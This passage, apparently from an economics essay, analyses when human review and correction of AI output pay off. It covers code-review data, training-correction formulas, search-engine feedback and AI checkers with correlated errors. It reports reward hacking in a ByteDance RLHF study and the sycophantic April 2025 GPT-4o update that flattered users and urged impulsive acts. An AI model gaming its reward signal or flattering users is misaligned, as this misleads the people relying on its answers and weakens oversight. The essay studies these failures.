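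A shortage of reviewers also can't raise the price of a check without limit if a firm can use the AI's output unchecked. At an error rate of 2%, a review prevents an average of $16 of damage, so the insurer would pay at most $16 for one. At 1%, it would pay at most $8. A shortage of clerks pushes their pay towards this limit, but a better AI lowers the limit unless the loss per error rises enough to compensate. If the law forbids unchecked letters, a better AI instead raises the most the insurer would pay for a review, from $26 to $28 in the $30 example.

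### Fewer errors per letter, more errors in total

If the number of letters triples and the error rate halves, total errors (N × p) still rise by half, as in the earlier example. There, the insurer could hire enough clerks to read every letter. Suppose instead that it can't hire anyone, and the clerks keep reading 1 million randomly chosen letters a month:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a month | 1 million | 3 million |
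| Error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong letters | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong letters that clerks catch | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Wrong letters that customers receive | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| Damage that one review prevents | $16 | $8 |

Customers receive more than five times as many wrong letters, but one review prevents half as much damage as before. So an increase in uncaught errors is poor evidence that an extra review has become more valuable.

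Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of output that gets a check when human capacity is fixed. In the notation used here for volume, and when there isn't enough time to check everything, it is

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × N)

Here m is the share of work that software can check, V is the human time available and κ is the time that one human check takes. If software can check 20% and people have time for half of the rest, the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If volume doubles, the checked share falls to 40%. If software can check everything, volume makes no difference. Gan points out that the formula covers only capacity, not the error rate of unchecked work or how people choose what to check.

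That choice matters because growth in volume can make an extra review more valuable if some letters are riskier than others. In the earlier example with an error rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the letters contained 60% of the errors. The clerks read all 100,000 of those risky letters, and reading one more letter from the rest would have lost $3.22. If volume triples, there are 300,000 risky letters, and clerks who still read 100,000 leave two-thirds of them unread. One more review is then worth $19, or $7 if the error rate also halves. This is the clearest way growth alone can raise the marginal return to output correction, but the effect stops once the insurer has enough clerks to read all the risky letters.

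Hiring may not keep up for long if volume grows by a constant percentage. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that when the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review staff delays a shortage of reviewers by only 2.6 years. If the time per review doesn't change, the error rate would have to fall by about 23% a year to keep the total number of errors constant at that rate of growth. The paper presents its limit on review capacity as an uncalibrated hypothesis. It applies the argument to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and scientific journals, but a hospital with a stable number of patients doesn't have this problem.

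Patent offices provide some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them with fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A rush of applications could have the same effect. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the increase to AI-assisted drafting.

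Capacity isn't always fixed, however. Gan found that the number of reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers now report less confidence in them. The number of reviews therefore shows no bottleneck, although each review may involve less work. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference were written entirely by AI, so human checking may have fallen even if the number of reviews per paper has not.

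### Whether lower prices create more checking

How much volume grows depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, which is how strongly customers respond to lower prices. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity sold by about 2%.

Suppose that a firm sells summaries of contracts for $10 each. Half of this pays a person to draft the summary, and half pays a person to check it. An AI then drafts for almost nothing, and competition brings the price down to $5. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the result is:

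| Elasticity | Change in summaries sold and checking hours | Change in all human hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 2 | +300% | +100% |

Total human work rises only if the elasticity is above 1, but checking hours rise at any elasticity above zero, as long as people still check every summary. The boost also comes only once, because when drafting is nearly free, a better AI can't reduce the price much further unless it makes checking faster. The insurer's demand for letters probably responds little to the cost of writing them, because customers write when they have an accident or a question about their policy.

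Bank tellers are the usual historical example of rising demand. Cash machines took over much of their work, yet the number of US tellers did not fall much for decades. The economist James Bessen argued that needing fewer tellers made each branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more dealing with customers. If each branch needs a third fewer tellers, banks need 50% more branches to keep the total number of tellers constant.

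How much cash machines contributed to this is disputed. During the same period, US lawmakers loosened the limits on where banks could open branches, which would probably have led to more branches anyway. The number of tellers later fell, after customers started to bank online and by phone. Gans concludes only that changes in how people work often coincide with growth in demand. The later fall also fits the condition in Kremer's model. Cash machines left tellers with a different task that customers still wanted, while phone banking let customers do without the branch.

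### Did review hold back software?

Programming is the best place to test the bottleneck argument, because AI tools spread there early and programmers keep detailed records. A programmer usually submits changes as a "pull request", which colleagues can review before the changes become part of the product. If AI speeds up writing code but people still have to review every change, pull requests should pile up waiting for review.

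METR's 2025 trial found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI, but this result is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks, which were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Checking the AI's code may have slowed them down, but the 19% figure doesn't separate checking from writing instructions or waiting. METR later started a new experiment, but many developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time for each task. METR considers the new results unreliable, though it thinks AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier.

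In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, to avoid a comparison group that included undetected AI users. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

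| Measure | Increase after adopting all three |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues interpret this as evidence of human bottlenecks and estimate a very low elasticity of substitution, 0.25, between AI output and human effort. In the two-task example above, that elasticity would mean that unlimited machine work could raise output by only 26%.

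Review may still not be the main bottleneck. The steepest drop in the table, from lines of code to files changed, happens before anyone reviews the work, and may only mean that AI writes longer code than people do. Pull requests grew almost as much as commits. Slow review could explain the later drop from pull requests to releases, but so could testing, planning or a fixed release schedule. The elasticity doesn't settle this, because the researchers estimated it from the same pattern.

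Evidence from four app marketplaces suggests another limit. Developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Either many of these apps were poor or people need time to discover them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. If nobody uses an app, reviewing its code more carefully adds almost nothing. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly warns that public software records show more activity but not how much more usable software there is or whether AI agents caused the increase.

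The most direct evidence on review comes from one mid-sized software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI tools without limits on use, and by the end of the period it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

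Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Comparing each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers in the same months, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because other methods gave smaller estimates and developers chose when to adopt the tools, but the evidence that AI increased pull requests is more convincing. Pull requests also got larger, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by splitting up their work, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

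The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Combining this growth with the reported review rates gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
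| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The typical reviewer wrote about three such reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled per reviewer. Careful review therefore behaved much like the fixed capacity in Gan's formula, growing only when more people did it.

But this didn't stop the company from tripling its output. It let AI tools review the code, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. Pull requests written by AI did take about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than similar ones by the same author. Still, the company treated human review as useful but partly dispensable, and it couldn't have grown this way if unreviewed code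 were unusable, as the strict bottleneck argument requires.

The value of the reviews it gave up is harder to judge. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a quick bug fix than with a new feature. The extra human reviews would have been worth little if these measures capture most of the harm, but they miss faults that take months to appear, and the study has no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain. A half-hour review that costs $50 and finds a serious fault once in every 200 reviews pays for itself if such a fault costs more than $10,000. He and colleagues could not measure how often human reviewers found serious faults or what those faults would have cost.

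## Correcting the system instead of the output

Reviewing a letter prevents at most one wrong letter, while correcting the system, for example by changing the AI's instructions, affects every later letter. If the AI writes ten times as many letters, removing a recurring fault prevents ten times as much damage, usually for about the same effort. This is the main reason to expect some human corrections to become more valuable as deployment grows.

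### When it pays to remove a fault

Suppose the AI leaves the claim number off 0.1% of letters. Customers notice at once, and a clerk sends a corrected letter, which costs $5. An engineer could remove the fault for $50,000. The fault costs an average of half a cent per letter, so removing it pays for itself after

$50,000 / (0.001 × $5) = 10 million letters

The insurer sends 1 million letters a month, so the fix would take ten months to pay for itself. A software company that serves a hundred such insurers with one system would recover the cost in three days. If the fault were a wrong deductible that nobody catches, at the usual loss of $1,000, removing it would pay for itself after 50,000 letters, which a single insurer sends in a day or two.

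| | Output correction | System correction |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One letter | Every later letter |
| When the firm pays | For each letter | Mostly once |
| Value if volume grows tenfold | The same | Ten times as much |
| Value if the fault becomes half as common | A review finds it half as often | Half as much |
| Harm from a bad correction | One spoiled letter | Possibly thousands before anyone notices |

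A better AI reduces the value of correcting either an output or the system, but only system corrections become more valuable as volume grows. If a fault becomes ten times rarer while volume grows a hundredfold, removing it from the system is worth ten times as much as before.

Someone has to find the fault first, and rarer faults are harder to find. A clerk who catches 80% of errors will catch a fault that affects 0.1% of letters about once in every 1,250 letters. If she needs to see it five times to recognise a pattern, she has to read about 6,250 letters, which costs about $31,000. For a fault that affects one letter in 100,000, five sightings would take 625,000 letters and cost $3.1 million, far more than the $50,000 repair. Customer complaints are a cheaper way to find such faults, if customers can tell something is wrong.

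The two kinds of correction therefore complement each other at first, because clerks who fix letters learn what to fix in the system. After that, fixing the system makes reviewing letters less valuable, because clerks have fewer faults left to find. Removing a costly fault from 0.1% of letters lowers the value of each review by 80 cents.

A mistake in a system correction is also expensive because it can affect many letters. Suppose the insurer sends 1 million letters a month, one change in 20 introduces a $1,000 error into 0.1% of them, and the insurer takes a month to notice. Each bad change costs $1 million, so the average change carries an expected loss of $50,000. A test that catches half the bad changes is worth $25,000 per change. At 100 million letters a month, the same test is worth $2.5 million per change, while carefully checking a single letter is worth no more than before.

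### Paying for accuracy at scale

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model how accurate an AI system a firm should pay for. A firm can leave a task to people, buy a system that does part of it, or buy one accurate enough to do everything that AI could do. In simplified notation, the firm's cost is

W × (1 − δ × r) + κ

W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task. δ is the share of the task that AI could take over in principle, and r is the fraction of that share that a particular system takes over. κ is the cost of building and running the system. It rises steeply with accuracy, because each improvement needs more data and computing power than the last.

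An invented example shows why volume matters. A firm pays $100,000 a year for a task, and AI could do 80% of it. A system that does four-fifths of that share costs $50,000 upfront, and one that does the full 80% costs $500,000. Running costs are negligible.

| System | Net saving, one firm | Net saving, 100 firms sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over four-fifths | $14,000 | $6.35 million |
| Takes over everything it could | −$420,000 | $7.5 million |

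The accurate system is worth paying for when a hundred firms share it, but a single firm should buy the cheaper one and let people do the rest.

Li and colleagues estimated these choices for 420 US work tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting vehicles. They surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes in these tasks, and trained image-recognition models to see how accuracy rises with data, training time and model size. The results depend enormously on who shares a system:

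| Who shares one system | Pay that full automation would replace | Pay that any automation would replace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Everyone in the US doing the same task | 95.8% | 99.6% |

These figures are shares of the pay for work that image recognition could do, which is a small part of the economy. Most of the increase comes early, since sharing systems only within narrowly defined industries would be enough to automate work that earns 96.7% of this pay.

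Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run choice and not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only weakly. When each firm builds its own system, the most common choice is no automation, which covers 89.2% of the pay. When everyone shares one system, partial automation covers 3.8%. Partial automation would be common in the long run only if firms can't share systems, perhaps because their work differs too much or their data are confidential. The economy-wide figure assumes that one system could serve everyone who does a task, and they present it as an upper bound.

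"Full automation" in this model means being as accurate as the workers, who also make mistakes. The model includes savings on pay but not the benefit of making fewer errors than people do. If each error costs $1,000, a provider with enough volume would have good reason to keep correcting its system beyond that point.

### How many training corrections to collect

So far, one repair has removed one fault completely. Training usually works more gradually. People correct many examples, the developer trains the model on them, and its error rate falls a little with each one. Suppose that after n corrections the error rate is

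p = a × n^(−b)

Here a is the starting error, or more exactly the error rate after a single correction, and b measures how fast the model learns. If b is 0.5, four times as many corrections halve the error rate. Each correction costs k, the system will produce N outputs before the corrections stop being useful, and each error costs L. If nobody reviews the outputs, the total cost of errors and corrections is

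N × L × a × n^(−b) + k × n

One more correction prevents N × L × a × b × n^(−b−1) of damage. The developer should keep collecting corrections until this amount falls to k, which gives the best number:

n* = (N × L × a × b / k)^(1/(1+b))

This is an original derivation, not a published result, and it depends on the assumed learning curve. With 1 million letters, a loss of $1,000 per error, a starting error of 2%, corrections at $50 each and b = 0.5, the insurer minimizes its total cost by collecting about 3,400 corrections. It spends $171,000 on them and still loses $342,000 to the remaining errors. With a billion letters, it should collect about 342,000 corrections, which is 100 times as many for 1,000 times as many letters, or a tenth as many per letter.

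Fixing the most common faults first would produce a curve like this. At b = 0.5, the hundredth most common fault is 1,000 times rarer than the most common one. If volume grows a thousandfold, a fault 1,000 times rarer becomes worth removing, so the developer can go 100 times further down the list.

Better base capability has the opposite effect. If the starting error falls tenfold, n* falls by a factor of about 4.6. The sizes of both effects depend on b:

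| b | Corrections if volume grows 1,000-fold | Corrections per output | Fall in n* if the starting error falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 533 times as many | About half as many | 8.1 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times as many | A tenth as many | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 32 times as many | About 3% as many | 3.2 times |

The best number of corrections grows faster with volume when learning is slow, meaning b is small. The value of one more correction then falls more slowly as corrections accumulate, so extra volume justifies many more of them. The hundredth correction is worth about 47% as much as the fiftieth at b = 0.1, but only 25% as much at b = 1. When b is large, the first corrections remove most of the errors and leave few for later ones to remove.

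Volume, loss per error and starting error appear in the formula only as a product, N × L × a. A developer should therefore collect more corrections if volume and stakes together grow faster than the starting error falls. Earlier, the insurer's volume tripled while its error rate halved. Those changes have different effects on the two kinds of correction, with the number of training corrections held fixed:

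| Change | Damage prevented by one more review | Damage prevented by one more training correction |
|---|---|---|
| Volume triples | No change | Triples |
| Error rate halves | Halves | Halves |
| Both | Halves | Rises by half |

The last column shows the value before the developer responds. A developer who can buy corrections at a constant price will buy more until the next one is again worth only k, so higher returns increase the number of corrections but not the value of the next one. If the people who can make corrections are scarce, their pay may rise instead.

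The formula can fail in several ways. A new model may make kinds of errors that the old corrections don't cover, or customers may start writing about a new type of policy. Either would shorten the period over which N counts outputs. Corrections may also fail to generalise. A correction that teaches the AI only one customer's deductible doesn't improve later letters to other customers. If only one correction in eight teaches the model something general, and b = 0.5, the developer should collect twice as many corrections but will still end up with twice the error rate.

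Some errors may be impossible to fix with training corrections, for instance because the AI never sees the relevant document. If these errors add a constant amount to the error rate, the developer loses more money, but n* stays the same because no number of corrections would remove them.

Li and colleagues' experiments give some idea of b, though they measured a different quantity, cross-entropy loss, which rises as a model gives the right answer a lower probability. In their fitted curves, the part of the loss that depends on training data falls with an exponent of 0.02 when the model chooses between two categories, and 0.44 when it chooses among 500. The example's b of 0.5 is optimistic by this standard.

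They also found that more data alone may achieve little. In one set-up with two categories, the system could replace 80.4% of the human work on the visual task. They estimated that doubling the training data would raise this only to about 81%, while increasing the data fourfold, the training steps fivefold and the model's size twentyfold would raise it to 91.1%. The value of more corrections therefore depends partly on whether the developer also pays for a model that can use them.

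### More feedback without better results

Experiments with language models suggest that more training material sometimes does harm, whereas in the formula one more correction never does. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A small number of human judgements can therefore influence an enormous number of outputs, but so can any mistake in what the reward model learned from them.

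*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding 5 million new training prompts to an original 1 million didn't improve a model at the Chinese company ByteDance. The model's test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

The reward model scored the model's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts, but the researchers read those answers and found that many were worse. The model had learned to produce patterns that raised its score without improving the answer, a problem known as reward hacking. This happened more often in answers with higher scores.

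The researchers then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, which were harder for the model and less prone to reward hacking. They also trained the model on coding and mathematics first. Together these changes raised its overall test score by 1.1 to 1.4 points, depending on the model's size and the test. Human judges also scored the resulting model higher, at 67.6 against 64.4 for a model trained on the original prompts. Performance got worse when the researchers kept 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead.

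This isn't direct evidence about human corrections. The researchers varied the number of prompts, not the number of human judgements, and AI models or programs scored all the answers. But the results do show how much depends on knowing the right answer:

| How the system scored answers | When test scores stopped improving |
|---|---|
| A program checked the answer, for example by running code | Still improving when training ended |
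| A model compared it with a known correct answer | After about 2,800 steps |
| A model scored it without a known correct answer | After about 2,100 steps |

The comparison isn't clean, because the tasks differed as well as the scoring methods. Code may be easier to keep improving than creative writing. Still, the pattern is consistent with precise corrections staying useful for longer than vague ones. When a clerk records the right deductible instead of just marking the letter "unhelpful", the developer can check future answers against that figure.

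### How quickly the gains shrink

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, measured how the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. They used a large AI model instead of human raters to judge pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers checked how highly the large model rated those picks.

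With M comparisons, the gain over a randomly chosen answer closely followed

constant + slope × √(log M)

This curve flattens quickly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million takes 500 times as many new comparisons as going from 600 to 6,000, but would add only about three-quarters as much.

The theory behind the curve treats training as a search for the best answer in a large pool. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 answers is about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. Comparisons help the developer find the best answers, but each additional standard deviation requires a far larger pool.

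Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit. If σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, the gain can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

K measures how far training moves the model from its original behaviour, and q is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If a developer has few comparisons, training the model harder to score well on the reward model can't raise the limit and may make the answers worse. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

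The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the flattening. For the smallest reward model, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line explained only 57.1%. But the square-root version fit significantly better for the larger reward models. Both curves still fit well when the researchers made the labels random enough to change about a third of them.

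Even with such a flat curve, more comparisons can be worth buying as a system's use grows. Suppose each unit of improvement is worth a fixed amount per output, and 600 comparisons is the best number at the current volume. If volume grows a thousandfold, the best number on this curve rises to about 420,000, or 700 times as many. Each extra comparison improves a single answer only slightly, but a large provider gets that improvement on every answer. This calculation goes slightly beyond the range that the researchers tested. It also assumes that an improvement in the large model's ratings is worth money to users.

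The main limitation is that the labels came from a model. Random errors in labels cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but preferences that human raters share, such as for long or flattering answers, don't.

### What search engines learn from their users

Search engines have used mass feedback for much longer than chatbots have. When people click on a result, they show the search engine which pages were useful. A click is much less precise than a correction, but it costs the company almost nothing.

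*Scale Effects in Web Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues) uses browsing records for two large search engines to measure how often people clicked on a result after a search, a sign that they had found what they wanted. The click rate rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of past clicks on results for the same query, the same shape Aouad and colleagues found.

The resemblance may be a coincidence, because most of the curve for search engines probably doesn't reflect learning. Popular queries, such as the name of a well-known website, are often easy to answer. To separate the effect of learning from that of easy queries, the search researchers followed about 18,000 fairly new queries that later received 1,000 to 2,000 clicks in a year. Over roughly the first 1,000 clicks, the click rate rose by only about 2 percentage points, from around 70%. Across all queries, the difference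 between rare and popular ones was about 20%.

Even 2 points could matter to a competitor. If a new search engine had a click rate of 60% without any user data and the established ones had 70%, the 2 points gained from 1,000 clicks would close a fifth of the gap.

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and changed only how much data from past searches it could use. People who didn't know where the results came from then rated them. More data clearly improved the results for rare queries and made almost no difference for popular ones, for which Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's.

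The extra data still matters, because rare queries made up 74% of the traffic in the study. But He and colleagues write in their search study that popular queries account for most searches, so the two studies probably define rare queries differently. Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment at a smaller Chinese search engine that had been using data from the market leader. When the smaller engine lost access, the click rate on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

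Data about one query can also improve results for another. He et al. grouped queries that led people to click on similar pages. Among 1.1 billion rare queries, they found about a tenth as many distinct aims as distinct queries. With more data overall, they could link more rare queries to common ones. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found a different kind of spillover at Yahoo: the search engine learned faster from other users when it had more data about each user. Studies that count only past clicks on the same query may therefore underestimate the benefit of scale.

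For the insurer, the thousandth correction of an ordinary deductible is probably worth very little, while the first few corrections for an unusual policy may be worth a lot. Growth brings in more customers with unusual policies, so each correction for them reaches more people. It also brings in free feedback about common cases, which leaves less for a paid reviewer to add there. A firm that wants the most from careful corrections should use them on cases that are too rare for free feedback to settle but common enough to recur.

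### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It also put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week, and this single update had reached a large share of them within days.

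OpenAI gave more detail in a second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

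Collecting more votes wouldn't have helped. Suppose that users' votes make a flattering version of the model look 5 percentage points better than it is. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to a million reduces the typical error from chance from about 5 points to 0.05, but the 5-point bias remains. A little over 100 careful judgements without that bias would give a more accurate answer than any number of votes. Careful judgements have their own biases, but the developer can at least ask a rater to explain her answer.

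Before OpenAI launched the update, a few of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

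The repair also shows how far one correction can reach:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed its general instructions late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

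According to OpenAI, the change to the instructions quickly reduced much of the harm. Correcting the behaviour one conversation at a time would have been impossible at that scale, and many of the people affected didn't know anything was wrong. OpenAI didn't publish measurements of how much the new instructions helped or how many people the update harmed.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions and be willing to block a launch over problems it can't measure exactly. This seems sensible, but one bad launch doesn't show how often such impressions are right. If testers also felt uneasy about many good updates, following their advice every time would delay a lot of improvements.

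Suppose OpenAI responds to each vague warning by delaying the update for a week to investigate. The delay prevents about four days of harm if the warning is right, but deprives users of a better model for a week if it is wrong. When a bad update does ten times as much harm per day as a good one does good, the delay is worthwhile if more than about 15% of warnings are right. That threshold is the same for a thousand users as for 500 million, because harm and benefit both grow with the number of users. The investigation costs the same regardless of the number of users, so a company with 500 million users can afford far more careful testing to find out which warnings are right.

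## Human labels and AI checkers

A few expert testers noticed that something was wrong with OpenAI's flattering update, but people can read only a tiny fraction of the output that hundreds of millions of users receive. An AI checker, meaning an AI that judges or corrects another AI's output, could read all of it for very little money. If it finds most of the errors, people may have little left to correct. There is now some evidence on how often checkers have the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warned about.

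### A second AI reads every letter

Suppose the insurer pays 5 cents a letter for a second AI to work out each reply from scratch. It flags every letter where its answer differs from the first AI's, and clerks read the flagged letters. A wrong letter escapes only if both AIs make the same mistake, so the checker's detection rate is

1 − s × g

Here s is the share of the first AI's errors on which the checker also goes wrong, and g is how often the two then give the same wrong answer. If each AI gets 2% of letters wrong, a million letters turn out like this:

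| s | g | Wrong letters flagged | Letters flagged | Value of also reading an unflagged letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated errors) | 60% | 99% | about 39,000 | −$4.80 |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 24,000 | −$0.08 |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 5,800 | $8.04 |

In the middle row, clerks read only 2.4% of the letters, but the insurer still gains about $11 million a month, as much as when they read them all. In the bottom row, the unflagged letters are still risky enough that clerks should read them all. These figures are based on clerks catching 80% of the errors in the letters they read, which may be optimistic for letters that have misled two AIs.

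Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured g on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from a different company would help only a little, because two models from the same company agreed just 2 to 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies.

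The table also needs s. Accurate models can seem to share errors merely because they agree so often. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) subtracts this chance agreement and still finds that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

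Some of the shared mistakes may be correct answers, because an answer key can be wrong, as one of Ahuja's was. This matters most for the strongest models, which make few other errors.

Shared errors also distort the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers they would not have given. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% to 41%).

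A cheap checker with many blind spots can still be worth using where human review isn't. At an error rate of 0.1%, having a clerk read every letter loses the insurer $4.20 per letter. The 5-cent checker pays for itself if it flags more than about 13% of wrong letters and no more than 1% of good ones. If it flags 5% of good letters, it has to catch about 38% of the wrong ones, because clerks waste more time on false alarms.

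Goel and colleagues also have evidence for this more hopeful view. They trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and across 12 pairs the stronger model gained more when the two models were less alike. An insurer needs a checker that costs little and makes different mistakes from the model it checks, but the checker doesn't have to be the best model available.

### What AI reviewers find in code

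Code review gives some idea of how much checkers catch outside multiple-choice tests. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) gave eight models 350 pull requests that people had already reviewed. No model found more than 31% of the problems the human reviewers had raised, and all eight did worse when given more of the surrounding material. If the insurer's checker caught 31% of wrong letters, reading an unflagged letter would still be worth about $6 at the original error rate.

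The gap is far larger for instruction files, the standing rules that programmers write for coding agents. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers reproduced 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people raised and experts confirmed. AI reviewers commented on formatting more often than people did (19% of comments versus 3%) and on missing content less often (5% versus 25%). When a person and an AI both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised something the AI missed in 109 of 139 cases.

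Both tests treat the human comments as the right answers. The AI gets no credit for a real fault that only it noticed, and a human comment that is only a matter of taste counts as a fault. The instruction-file test also required a very close match. So the percentages show how badly AI reviewers imitate people, which isn't quite the same as how many faults they miss. A firm deciding whether to keep both kinds of reviewer would want to know how often each finds a serious problem that the other misses.

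Still, I find the pattern in the comments convincing. Whether a rule is missing depends on what the team wants, and much of that isn't in the file. Even a better model may still miss the rule if nobody tells it what they want, just as a clerk who can phone the customer keeps an advantage over an AI that can't.

AI reviewers propose precise fixes more often than people do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counted 88,011 suggested code changes from AI agents in 155,397 review conversations, or 57 per 100 conversations, compared with 21 per 100 from people. The paper treated a suggestion as adopted if a later change modified the same line, so even an adopted suggestion may have been wrong.

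Evidence from records of everyday work is mostly inconclusive. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests got no review and AI agents did a substantial part of the reviewing that took place. In another study, of 278,790 review conversations, people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies of the same dataset reach opposite conclusions about review effort, depending on which projects and AI agents they include.

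### A few human labels to correct many AI judgements

An AI checker's verdicts can't show how often the checker is wrong, so someone has to compare a sample of them with the truth. A label is a person's verdict on one output. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining a small number of human labels with a large number of AI judgements.

Suppose the insurer wants to know what share of its letters fully answer the customer's question. An AI judge reads a million letters and approves 85%. Clerks then label 500 random letters without seeing its verdicts, and it turns out that the AI approved 5 percentage points more of these than they did. The corrected estimate is 80%. In general,

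estimate = average of f over N letters + average of (Y − f) over n letters

where f is the AI's verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y is the true answer, N is the number of letters the AI judges and n is the number people label. The variance of this estimate, which measures how far it tends to be off by chance, is roughly

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

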